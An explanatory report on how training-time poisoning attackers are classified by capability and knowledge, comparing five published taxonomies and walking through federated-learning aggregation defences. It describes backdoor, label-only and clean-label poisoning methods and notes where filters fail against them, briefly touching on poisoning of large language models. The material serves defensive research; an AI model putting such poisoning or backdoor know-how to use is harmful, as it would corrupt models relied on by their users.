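# How attackers on machine-learning training are classified by capability, and why defences cannot be compared without it

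## What is a training-time attack, and what does it mean to defend against one?

A training-time attack, or poisoning attack, is deliberate interference with the data, the updates or the process from which a machine-learning model learns. An attacker might relabel spam as legitimate mail among the examples that train a spam filter, or take over some of the phones that jointly train a keyboard's word predictor. Training then finishes and produces a model with a fault the attacker chose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, when the target was a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

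Researchers have proposed many more defences since then. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences for just one style of training, federated learning. Each defence assumes a certain attacker capability, meaning what the attacker can change, control, know or coordinate, and these assumptions differ a great deal from paper to paper.

### How a model learns

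A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe learning as follows. The parameters form a long vector, a cost function measures how wrong the model's answers are, and learning means changing the vector so that the cost falls. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent. At each step the computer draws a few examples, estimates the gradient (the direction in which the cost rises fastest) and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

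xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · g

Here xₜ is the parameter vector at step t, g is the estimated gradient and γ is the step size. Every training example changes the parameters through this formula, which applies equally to legitimate examples and ones planted by an attacker.

When training is too large for one machine, a central server keeps the parameters and several worker machines each estimate a gradient from their share of the data. The server combines the estimates, usually by averaging them, and uses the result to update the parameters. The formula it uses to combine them is called the aggregation rule.

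### Federated learning

Federated learning carries this arrangement out of the data centre. Many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together while each keeps its raw data to itself. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, break a typical round of training into five steps:

1. The server selects clients from those available, for example phones that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
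2. The selected clients download the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and computes an update.
4. The server collects the updates and aggregates them.
5. The server changes the shared model accordingly, and the next round begins.

The update may be a single gradient. In federated averaging, a common variant, each client instead trains for several passes over its own data and sends back the resulting change in the parameters.

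Two federated learning settings matter throughout this report. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or similar devices. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of a million to ten billion devices, of which the server samples 50 to 5,000 each round, so a given phone may take part once or never. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations such as banks or hospitals. There are typically two to a hundred of them, and most or all take part in every round.

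In both settings the server has access to the updates but never to the raw data. Where a cryptographic method called secure aggregation hides individual updates, the server can read only their sum. An attacker who controls a client can therefore corrupt the model in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker changes or adds training examples and then lets training run as designed. In update poisoning, which many papers call model poisoning, the attacker sends a false update in place of the one honest training would produce.

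### Attacks during training and attacks in use

In an inference-time attack, the attacker alters an input to a model already in service, for instance by changing a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model gets it wrong. The model's parameters stay the same, so the damage ends with that input. Poisoning changes the model itself, so everyone who uses it afterwards gets the altered version.

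Backdoor attacks can involve changing data both during and after training. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature, the trigger. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. Some backdoors require control of only the training data. Avent and colleagues describe "semantic backdoors", whose trigger occurs naturally, so the attacker need not change any input after training. For example, a model might learn to label every green car a bird. Vassilev and colleagues' claim that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data is therefore a little too strong.

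### Goals and capabilities

Some attackers want to lower the model's overall accuracy, in what researchers call an untargeted or availability attack. Others want one chosen error, such as having a piece of malware classified as safe, or a backdoor they can trigger later. Researchers use the terms "targeted" and "backdoor" inconsistently. Avent and colleagues use them for the same thing, Khan and colleagues treat backdoors as a kind of targeted attack, and Vassilev and colleagues treat the two as separate categories.

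Avent and colleagues describe a continuum between untargeted and targeted attacks. An attack that lowers accuracy for everyone except a small group of clients begins to resemble a targeted attack. An attack aimed at a particular feature is in effect untargeted if every example in the evaluation set has that feature. The attacker's goal still matters to a defender, because routine measurements reveal a general loss of accuracy but usually not a backdoor.

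An attacker's capability is separate from their goal. An attacker who can send false updates from one client may use them to wreck the model or to plant a backdoor in it, and an attacker who can't send false updates may still plant the backdoor through poisoned examples. How much a capability helps the attacker depends on the setting. Control of one client may have no effect among millions of phones but a large effect among ten hospitals.

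The damage an attack does is easily confused with the capabilities it requires. Khan and colleagues call backdoor and other targeted attacks much weaker than untargeted ones because they affect only some inputs. This ranks attacks by the breadth of the damage, not by what the attacker needs to succeed. A backdoor can require less of the attacker, since Avent and colleagues report that a single poisoned update may be enough to introduce one. They also argue that the field cannot evaluate proposed defences until it clearly defines attackers' capabilities, and they offer one of several published lists of dimensions for doing so.

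### The main families of defence

Filtering, or data sanitization, removes suspect examples before training. An early method by Nelson and colleagues dropped any example that made the model less accurate when added; later methods look for outliers or unusual clusters. Vassilev and colleagues note that filtering works better when the poisoned share is fairly large and less well against stealthy attacks. It also requires someone to look at the data, so it cannot be applied directly to federated learning.

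Robust aggregation replaces the average of the clients' updates with a rule that limits how far extreme updates can move the result. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single client can make the average take any value. For example, if four honest clients report 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 for one parameter, a fifth client can make the average −10 by sending −54.4. Hitting the target exactly requires knowing the other four values, which Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker does. An attacker without that knowledge can still do plenty of harm by sending a large number.

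The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately, which is 1.0 in this example. The trimmed mean, as *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines it, discards a fixed fraction of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest, then averages the rest. Cutting one value from each end of the example gives about 0.97, compared with an honest average of 1.1. Both rules need an honest majority, and the trimmed mean must also cut a fraction at least as large as the attacker controls.

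Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. For n clients, of which up to f may be malicious, it scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates nearest to it. The update with the lowest score becomes the result. In the example, n is 5 and f is 1, so each score uses only the two nearest neighbours. Krum picks 1.0, which scores 0.05, while −54.4 scores above 6,000. Krum uses only near neighbours because, if it summed distances to all the updates, two attackers could cooperate. One would send a huge value to shift the centre of the group, and the other would send a value at the shifted centre, which the rule would then pick. The proof for Krum requires n to exceed 2f + 2.

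Bounding the norm limits how long an update may be. In the usual form, given in *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, the server divides each update by the larger of 1 and its length over a threshold M. Short updates therefore pass unchanged, and long ones shrink to length M. With M set at 2, the false value above shrinks from −54.4 to −2 and the average is 0.48. The attacker still pulls the result the wrong way, but by a limited amount. Some versions add random noise to the total to blur what remains of any one client's influence, but that noise can reduce accuracy.

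A certificate is a proof that no attacker within a stated limit can change a given prediction or model. One way to obtain one is to split the training examples into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. Each example belongs to only one part, so an added example can change at most one vote. When 60 of 100 models vote for one label and 40 for another, nine added examples leave the count at 51 to 49 in the worst case, and the prediction doesn't change. The drawback is that each model learns from about a hundredth of the data. Zhang and colleagues also describe CRFL, a method that certifies federated models against backdoors by clipping and perturbing the parameters. A certificate covers every attack within its limit, including attacks not yet invented, but guarantees nothing about attacks outside it.

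### When a defence works

Resistance alone is cheap. A server that ignores its clients and always answers zero is immune to every attack, as Yin and colleagues point out, and it learns nothing. They ask instead how accurate a robust method can be. Take m machines with n examples each, all drawn from the same source, and let an attacker control a fraction α of the machines. For a well-behaved class of problems, those with strongly convex costs, no method can bring the error below the order of

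α/√n + 1/√(nm)

The right-hand term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the total amount of data grows. The left-hand term is the attacker's contribution, and adding more machines does not reduce it if the attacker's share of them stays the same. The trimmed mean's error is of this order, so no defence could do much better in this setting.

That result depends on the machines holding similar data. Clients in federated learning often do not, and then the ordinary mean may be the better defence, even though one false update can steer it anywhere. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, trained image classifiers on ten clients, one of which relabelled each class b as 9 − b but otherwise followed the training procedure. When every client held images of a single class, all the aggregation rules lost accuracy,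 but the mean lost least. The trimmed mean failed outright on the neural networks.

The likely reason is that a client with the only pictures of the digit 3 sends updates unlike any other client's, and trimming discards much of the information in them. The mean keeps that information. It also keeps the poisoned client's updates, but a client that computes its update honestly from real images with false labels can do only limited harm. Peng and colleagues also prove that, with data this uneven, the lasting error under the mean is of order δ²ξ², where δ is the poisoned fraction of clients and ξ measures how far the honest clients' gradients differ from their average. Their bound for the trimmed mean has an extra factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², which is about 1.6 when a tenth of the clients are poisoned and 25 when four tenths are.

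If the same client can send any update it likes, the harm it can do is no longer limited, and the case for the mean no longer holds. The trimmed mean's output stays within a fixed multiple of the honest clients' spread, whatever the attacker sends. This rules out the unlimited damage that the mean allows, but it does not make the trimmed mean accurate on such uneven data, because the attacker can still send the update that false labels would have produced. With evenly shuffled data, however, the mean was visibly the least accurate rule even against false labels in the simplest of the experiments by Peng and colleagues.

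Which of the two rules is the better defence therefore depends on the attacker and on how the data are distributed. The choice of attack can also change which defence looks better in a test. *XFED* (2026) reports experiments in which two existing update-poisoning attacks, MPAF and PoisonedFL, had some effect on the median and the trimmed mean but a negligible effect on several other defences.

"The trimmed mean works" is thus an incomplete claim. To complete it, we have to specify the attacker, the attacker's goal, and how much the defence itself reduces accuracy. The attacker here is a minority of clients, no larger than the fraction trimmed, who can send any updates they please. The goal matters because defences against a general loss of accuracy often fail to stop a backdoor, as Avent and colleagues observe. The reduction in accuracy from trimming is largest for honest clients whose data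 resemble nobody else's.

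## Which dimensions have researchers used to describe the attacker?

Computer-security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants and what the attacker can do. A full description of what the attacker can do is called an attacker profile. Researchers have proposed several lists of what a profile should contain, and five of them, published between 2006 and 2025, supply most of the vocabulary now in use. The five lists differ largely because they were written for different problems.

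### Spam filters and intrusion detectors

An intrusion detection system watches network traffic for signs of an attack. Experts used to write its rules by hand, but those rules often missed new kinds of intrusion, so researchers turned to systems that learn from examples. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) asked what an adversary could achieve by mis-training such a system. The adversary might get a particular intrusion past it, or cause so many errors that the administrators switch it off.

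They sorted attacks along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack alters training through control over the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the system for weaknesses.
- **Specificity.** The attack may concern one particular input or any input from a broad class, with a continuous range in between.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets hostile traffic classified as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

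When Barreno and colleagues introduced their classes of attack, they also matched defences to them, though they described these ideas as speculative. They proposed regularization against all causative attacks, because it penalises complicated models and so limits how much unusual examples can distort the result. They proposed randomising the boundary between normal and hostile inputs against targeted causative attacks, because a small shift in that boundary does more to hinder an attacker who cares about a single input than one who will accept any error.

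Four years later, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) applied the axes to SpamBayes, a spam filter. In one example, a spammer plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" but first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two are identical to a filter that only checks which words occur. If the filter trains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, it may let the sales pitch through. This is a causative integrity attack, and a targeted one if the spammer has only that pitch to send.

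Of the three axes, only influence describes a capability, as Barreno and colleagues note, and it has just two values. Every training-time attack is causative, so someone who can slip three emails into the training set falls into the same class as someone who controls half of it. The 2010 paper discusses, but does not make into axes, what fraction of the data the attacker controls, whether the attacker can choose the labels, how much of the training set the attacker has seen, and whether the attacker knows the training algorithm. It assumes that the attacker does know the algorithm, on the principle that overestimating an attacker is the safer mistake.

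### Adding what the attacker knows

After a decade of work on attacks and defences, *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) set out a scheme that treats the attacker's knowledge as a separate dimension. Biggio and Roli wanted researchers to test different systems under the same assumptions about the attacker. They had seen in malware detection that a weak attack can make a model look robust. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files when the detector used a nonlinear model, and they suspected that nonlinearity made it robust. Biggio, Roli and co-workers then built an attack that follows the gradient of the model's output, and it evaded nonlinear models as well. The earlier attack had been strong enough to evade only linear models. Both attacks took place at inference time, but a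 defence against poisoning can also look strong because the attack used to test it was weak.

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and combine the three in one formula. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker starts from a set of samples S and looks for

S* = the S′ in Φ(S) that maximises A(S′, θ)

The function A represents the attacker's goal by measuring success. The set Φ(S) represents capability and contains the manipulations open to the attacker. A malware author, for instance, can add instructions that never run but must keep the harmful ones working. The symbol θ represents the attacker's knowledge, which consists of the training data D, the features X that the model uses, the learning algorithm f, and the trained parameters w.

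Biggio and Roli describe the attacker's knowledge, θ, in terms of the training data D, the features X, the learning algorithm f and the model's parameters w. A hat marks a component for which the attacker has only a substitute. With perfect knowledge, θ = (D, X, f, w). With limited knowledge, the attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, gathers similar data and trains a stand-in model on it, so θ = (D̂, X, f, ŵ). With zero knowledge, θ = (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), though Biggio and Roli caution that the attacker always knows something. For example, anyone attacking an animal image classifier knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels.

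They also ask for a curve instead of a single score. The tester gradually increases the attack's strength, for instance by adding more poisoned examples, and plots accuracy at each step. A model that is more accurate without an attack may lose accuracy faster than another as the attack gets stronger, and a test at one strength can miss the point where the two curves cross.

### Adding coordination and timing

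Neither scheme has a place for many attackers who act together, or for an attacker who gets several turns. Federated learning makes both possible. Avent and colleagues, whose survey appeared in 2019, therefore listed five characteristics of an adversary:

| Characteristic | Values |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | **Data poisoning:** alters the clients' training data. **Update poisoning:** alters the updates sent to the server. **Evasion:** alters inputs to the finished model. |
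| Model inspection | **Black box:** cannot inspect the parameters before or during the attack. **Stale white box:** can inspect only an old version. **White box:** can inspect the parameters directly. |
| Participant collusion | **Non-colluding:** participants cannot coordinate. **Cross-update:** past participants can coordinate with future ones. **Within-update:** participants in the same round can coordinate. |
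| Participation rate | **Single round**, as is likely for one phone among millions. **Continuous**, as is likely for one hospital among ten. |
| Adaptability | **Static:** fixes the attack at the start. **Dynamic:** can change it as training progresses. |

Avent and colleagues meant the list to help weigh proposed defences, and they add that it is incomplete and that researchers could study many other characteristics. They deliberately leave out attackers who take over the central server. Such attackers can easily corrupt the model in any way, but Avent and colleagues set the case aside because it looks much the same in federated learning as in a data centre. More surprisingly, the list has no row for the number of clients the attacker controls.

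A later survey, *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024), adds whether the attacker knows the aggregation rule and how much computing power the attacker has. Both bear directly on defences. Computing power matters because some attacks require a large search for the most damaging update.

### Separating data, labels and code

The next scheme returned to training in one place. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, reviewed more than a hundred papers on poisoning and wanted to match each attack with the defences that could stop it. Biggio and Roli are among the co-authors, and the scheme keeps their division into goal, knowledge and capability. What it adds is the situation of the victim, who may be in one of three settings:

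- **Training from scratch.** The victim runs the training but collects data from outside sources.
- **Fine-tuning.** The victim downloads an existing model from an untrusted source and trains part of it further on collected data.
- **Outsourced training.** The victim supplies the data and an untrusted third party does all the training.

In the outsourced setting, the attacker may be the trainer, who controls the whole process. The victim can still check the model's accuracy on separate data before accepting it. In the other two settings, the attacker can alter only a share of the training data. Cinà and colleagues grade this share as small (up to 10%), medium (up to 30%) or high.

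They also separate control of examples from control of labels. A label-flip attack changes only the labels. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct, perhaps because human experts assign them, and the attacker slightly changes the examples. They also add the test data to the components of the attacker's knowledge, after finding that some attacks work only if the attacker knows in advance exactly which inputs the model should get wrong. Earlier papers had relied on this knowledge without stating it.

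Unusually, Cinà and colleagues describe the defender in the same way. A defence may need the poisoned training data, a separate clean data set, control over training, or access to the model's parameters. Someone who has bought a finished model without its training data cannot use a filter that needs that data, however well the filter performs in tests.

The taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was an attempt to unify the earlier frameworks into standard terminology. For models that make predictions, as opposed to those that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities:

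- **Training data control:** inserting or modifying training examples.
- **Model control:** changing the model's parameters, either by planting a trigger in the model or by sending false updates in federated learning.
- **Testing data control:** altering the inputs to a model in service.
- **Label limit:** a restriction on the attacker's control over the labels of training examples.
- **Source code control:** changing the learning program, such as its random number generator or a library from a third party.
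- **Query access:** submitting inputs and receiving the model's answers.

The label limit is an odd entry because it describes something the attacker cannot do. Model control is the broadest entry. It covers both a supplier who edits every parameter of a model before selling it and the owner of one phone whose update the server averages with thousands of others. These two attackers require entirely different defences.

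The attacker's knowledge is a separate dimension with three levels. White-box attackers know everything about the system, including its training data. Black-box attackers know little or nothing about it, though they may be able to query it. Grey-box attackers fall between the two, and Vassilev and colleagues refer to the FAIL model of Suciu and co-workers for a finer division of this middle level.

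### How the schemes fit together

The table below compares the five schemes. "In text" means that the authors discuss the matter but do not include it as a dimension, and a dash means that the scheme has no entry for it.

| | Barreno and colleagues | Biggio and Roli | Avent and colleagues | Cinà and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the attacker can change** | Training data, or nothing in training | The same, within stated limits | Clients' data or updates | Training data, or all of training if outsourced | Training data, model or source code |
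| **Control of labels** | In text | – | – | Label-flip or clean-label | Label limit |
| **Share controlled** | In text | Attack strength, plotted as a curve | – | Percentage of the data | – |
| **Knowledge of the model** | In text | Features, algorithm, parameters | Current, old or no parameters | Algorithm, parameters and settings | White, grey or black box |
| **Knowledge of the data** | In text | Training data | – | Training and test data | Part of the same three levels |
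| **Knowledge of the defence** | – | – | – | – | Part of white box |
| **Coordination** | – | – | Three values | – | – |
| **How often the attacker acts** | – | – | One round or continuous | – | – |
| **Revision during training** | – | – | Static or dynamic | – | – |
| **Compromised server or trainer** | – | – | In text | Outsourced training | Model or source code control |

None of the schemes covers every dimension. Avent and colleagues leave out labels, source code and the share of clients the attacker controls. Vassilev and colleagues also leave out the share of clients, along with everything about coordination and timing. Cinà and colleagues have no entry for timing because they assume the victim collects the training set and then uses it. That assumption is weaker for models that companies keep updating with user feedback, where an attacker can watch the model change and respond.

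Researchers in newer subfields have drawn up their own lists of dimensions instead of extending an old one. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks by the poisoned examples, the trigger, the planted behaviour and the way the attacker deploys them, along with six measures of success. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) places attackers on four axes, each presented as a scale from the weakest adversary to the strongest. One axis is the attacker's position, as an outsider, a user with limited access, or someone in the supply chain. Another is the attacker's goal, which confuses intent with capability, because wanting to steal private data rather than disrupt the service does not in itself make an attacker stronger or weaker.

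### One word for several attackers

Two schemes may use the same word for different attackers. Suppose an attacker knows that a spam filter is a neural network and which features it uses, but has seen neither its training data nor its parameters. The attacker collects similar emails, trains a substitute model and designs the attack against that. Biggio and Roli call this attacker grey-box. Five years later Cinà and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, called the same procedure a black-box transfer attack, though they acknowledge that the name is loose because the attacker has partial knowledge. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a black-box attacker has query access and no other knowledge of the model, which would exclude the attacker in this example.

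Avent and colleagues use "black box" even more narrowly, for an attacker who cannot see the model's parameters but may see its outputs. The term, as they use it, does not imply anything about what the attacker knows of the data. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, a study of poisoning in deployed federated systems, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) avoid the term and use "nobox" for an attacker who has access to neither parameters nor outputs.

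Researchers also define "grey box" and "white box" differently. Vassilev and colleagues' grey-box attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters, whereas Li and colleagues' can inspect the parameters of a particular version of the model, possibly an old one. Vassilev and colleagues' definition of "white box" includes knowledge of the training data, which no ordinary client in federated learning has, because every other client keeps its data to itself. By Avent and colleagues' definition, the same client is white-box as soon as it can read the current parameters.

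These labels are clearer when they describe only the attacker's view of the model. A white-box attacker sees the current parameters, and a stale white-box attacker sees an old version of them. An attacker with query access sees only outputs, and a no-box attacker sees neither parameters nor outputs. A paper then needs to state separately what the attacker knows about the data, the architecture and the aggregation rule.

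"Adaptive" is worse, because its three meanings belong to three different dimensions.

The first dimension is when the attacker chooses the poisoned data. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn continuously from human feedback. At each step, the model receives a poisoned example with probability ε and an honest one otherwise. The paper's "dynamic adaptive adversary" chooses each poisoned example after seeing everything the learning algorithm has done so far. At the other extreme, an attacker poisons the data set once, before training.

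In the second meaning, which Vassilev and colleagues use, an attack is "adaptive" if its designers take the system's protections into account. For example, an attacker might learn that the server uses the trimmed mean and keep each false value just inside the range the rule accepts. This attacker is adaptive in the second sense even if the plan never changes.

In statistics, "adaptive" describes what the adversary knows about the sample. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, call an adversary adaptive if it sees the sample before deciding what to corrupt, and oblivious if it must decide before the sample is drawn. With a sample of 1,000 points and a limit of 10%, the adaptive adversary reads all 1,000 and then picks up to 100 to replace. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) had drawn the same distinction in *On the power of adaptivity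 in statistical adversaries*.

These meanings can conflict, and neither kind of adaptive attacker can do everything the other can. An attacker who reads a finished data set, replaces the most useful tenth of it and then waits for training to begin is adaptive under Blanc and Valiant's definition but static under that of Bose and colleagues. The dynamic adversary that Bose and colleagues describe cannot read honest examples that have yet to arrive, and can poison only randomly selected steps.

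Three pairs of terms keep the meanings apart:

- A **static** attack is fixed before training starts, and a **dynamic** attack changes as training goes on.
- A **defence-aware** attack is one designed against the particular defence in use. Its opposite ignores the defence or is ignorant of it.
- A **sample-adaptive** attacker sees the drawn data before corrupting it, and a **sample-oblivious** attacker does not.

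An attack can often combine these dimensions freely. Someone who flips labels once, before training, choosing the number to evade a known filter, is making a static, defence-aware attack. A client that recomputes its false update every round without considering how the server will combine it is making a dynamic attack that is not defence-aware.

### Are the dimensions independent?

If the dimensions were fully independent, a researcher could list every type of attacker by taking every combination of values. Barreno and colleagues did this in 2010 with three independent axes of two values each, which give at least eight classes of attack. Because two of those axes describe goals, the claim that the axes are independent mostly means that an attacker with a given capability may have any of those goals.

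Cinà and colleagues found an exception when a client hires an outside firm to train a model. The firm controls the whole process, the most powerful position in their scheme, yet it cannot pursue one of the simplest goals, reducing overall accuracy, because the client would notice when checking the model. The firm can still plant a backdoor, which leaves ordinary accuracy intact, or damage the model in a way that an accuracy check does not measure. For example, Cinà and co-workers have designed an attack that makes a model slower.

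The links among capabilities are tighter. Without evasion, the values that Avent and colleagues list combine in 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 ways, but some of these combinations describe no possible attacker. To send a false update, an attacker must control a client that the server has selected, and the server sends every selected client the current model. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore reject update poisoning without access to the model as invalid, which removes 12 combinations. An attack confined to a single round cannot be revised later, so "single round" and "dynamic" exclude each other unless earlier participants can pass on what they saw to later ones. That removes another 10 combinations and leaves 50.

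Other combinations are possible but unlikely. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two of eight attackers realistic, and they drop three of the other six because of cost or motive. An attacker who has broken into enough phones to see the current model in most rounds could still use only false training data. Shejwalkar and colleagues think this unreasonable because the same access allows a stronger attack.

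They also rule out a no-box attacker who keeps revising poisoned data, since an attacker without feedback has nothing to react to. An attacker who can query the model in training does get feedback, and Bose and colleagues point out that one with enough side knowledge can infer hidden parameters from predictions alone. In the deployed systems that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, however, users query a different model from the one in training, so queries reveal nothing useful. A label such as "black box, dynamic" might therefore describe a serious attacker or an impossible one, depending on which model the attacker can query.

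Some dimensions increase together gradually. An attacker who controls more devices also takes part in training more often and sees the current model more often. Suppose a server picks 1,000 of a million phones each round. An attacker with one phone has a 0.1% chance of being picked. With 100 phones, the chance that the server picks at least one is about 10%, with 1,000 it is 63%, and with 3,000 it is 95%. An attacker with one phone may take part only once and then be left with an old copy of the model, while an attacker with 3,000 phones, only 0.3% of the total, takes part in nearly every round and almost always sees the current model. Experimenters who vary the number of compromised phones but give the attacker the current model in every round are therefore testing, at the low end of the range, an attacker who would hardly ever exist in such a system.

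## What can the attacker change: labels, examples, model updates or the training process?

An annotator who mislabels photographs and a technician who runs the training server can both plant a backdoor, but hardly any defence works against both. They differ in how much they can change the model's parameters and in whether the defender can see what they changed.

A model with one parameter shows how far each kind of access reaches. Suppose the model predicts w·x for an input x between 0 and 1, the correct label y is 0 or 1, and w is currently 0.5. With squared loss, (y − wx)², a training example pushes w by

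u = 2x(y − wx)

which is the gradient with its sign reversed. Whatever the example, u lies between −1 and 1. Ten clients train this model together, and the server averages their updates. Nine honest clients send +0.2 each. The tenth holds one example, with x = 0.4 and y = 1. Honest training on it gives +0.64, and the average is then 0.244.

### Labels only

An attacker who can change only the tenth client's label can change it from 1 to 0. This lowers the client's update from +0.64 to −0.16 and the average from 0.244 to 0.164. The attacker can't do more damage because the label affects only the error, y − wx, and the input that multiplies the error stays at 0.4.

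Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker who wants to ruin the model's overall accuracy may have to flip a large percentage of the labels.

An attacker who can change only labels can still plant a backdoor, even though the usual method puts the trigger into some of the training images. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed this in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* by changing 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and none of the images. The backdoor worked 99.4% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.8%.

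By changing only the labels, an attacker can train a model to respond to a trigger that appears in none of its training images. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a paper on auditing labels, explains the method. The attacker first trains a model on a conventionally backdoored copy of the data and records how its parameters change. The attacker then looks for labels that would make training on the clean images change the parameters in the same way. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters and not on how training produced them, so a model trained with these labels ends up with much the same backdoor.

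Crowd workers who are paid to annotate images can change the labels. So can whoever controls the teacher model in knowledge distillation, where a new model trains on the teacher's answers instead of human labels.

Looking for tampered images can't detect a label-only backdoor, because the attacker hasn't changed any images. Checking the labels against the images can still work, depending on what the check looks for. Some defences assume that all the poisoned examples belong to one class or share one label, but *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* points out that a label-only backdoor need not have either property.

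When an attacker can change only labels, the defender can also safely preprocess the inputs. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) developed a method for proving limits on what poisoning can do to a training run. To get useful guarantees against flipped labels on a set of handwritten digits, they first compressed each image to 32 numbers. This is sound because the compression uses only the images, which this attacker cannot change. An attacker who could alter the images could also distort the compression. In Peng and colleagues' federated learning experiments, the same restriction to labels allowed the plain mean to outperform the robust rules.

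### Examples that somebody else labels

In many systems the attacker can supply examples but not label them. Security companies, for example, collect suspicious files from public threat-intelligence platforms, where anyone can submit a file. They label the files with antivirus signatures or similar tools and train malware classifiers on them. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label setting realistic and cite an incident on VirusTotal in which someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to make the service misclassify it.

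In the small example, an attacker who cannot change the tenth client's label from 1 can still reduce x to 0. This removes the client's honest contribution, bringing its update to 0 and the average to 0.18. The attacker cannot reverse that contribution, because no choice of x makes the update negative. A clean-label attacker can do more to a large model, because one example changes many parameters that the model also uses for other inputs.

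Even so, a clean-label backdoor, which uses only correctly labelled examples, takes more work. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that the standard backdoor fails under this restriction. A model that can already recognise a bird from its shape doesn't need to rely on a small pattern in the corner. The attack succeeded once the birds in the poisoned images were hard to recognise from their usual features, which made the trigger pattern the easiest clue. Another approach, feature collision, alters a picture so that it looks the same to people but the model's internal representation of it resembles that of something else. According to Vassilev and colleagues, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than ordinary ones.

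An attacker who leaves the labels correct escapes the simplest checks, because a person who reviews the training set finds birds labelled as birds. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, recommends label audits against mislabelled poison. Against the clean-label kind, it recommends closer study of the model's internal representations, or training methods that are themselves robust. The study of representations has to go beyond the basic spectral filter, which looks for examples that stand out in one direction, because clean-label poison can sit among the legitimate examples of its class. In malware detection, Severi and co-workers also found that spectral signatures and activation clustering, two established filters that examine representations, were ineffective against clean-label backdoors.

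### Parts of existing examples

Some attackers can alter only part of each record. Industrial plants use anomaly detectors that engineers retrain on new sensor data because the normal readings drift. An attacker who has compromised a few sensors can feed in false readings during retraining, so that the detector later classifies a real attack as normal. In vertical federated learning, which Lyu, Yu and Yang describe in *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020), several organisations hold different attributes of the same people. If a bank holds incomes and a shop holds purchases, a dishonest shop could falsify the purchases in every record but none of the incomes.

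Changes of this sort have a formal definition in work on certificates. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, call a change bounded if the attacker picks up to n training examples and replaces each pair (x, y) with a pair (x̃, ỹ) such that

‖x − x̃‖ₚ ≤ ε and ‖y − ỹ‖_q ≤ ν

The number ε limits the change to the input, and ν limits the change to the label. The subscripts p and q specify how each change is measured. With p = ∞, the paper's choice, no single feature may move by more than ε. Label flipping is the case ε = 0, and a clean-label attack with small alterations is the case ν = 0.

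The definition allows n to be the size of the whole data set. The attacker can then alter every example slightly, as a supplier of images might do by adding faint noise to all of them. Sosnin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict household electricity use and could still prove a meaningful limit on its error when the attacker could alter every example. In the ten-client example, an attacker with ε = 0.1 and no control of the label can lower x from 0.4 to 0.3. The update is then 0.51 and the average is 0.231, barely different from the honest average.

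The choice of p affects which attackers a certificate covers. An attacker who has hacked one sensor can report any value for one feature but can't change the others. A certificate for p = ∞ and a small ε does not cover this attacker, however many altered examples it allows for, because the attacker can change that one feature by more than ε. The defender needs either a measure that counts altered features instead of measuring the largest alteration, or an ε so large that the guarantee would probably be worthless.

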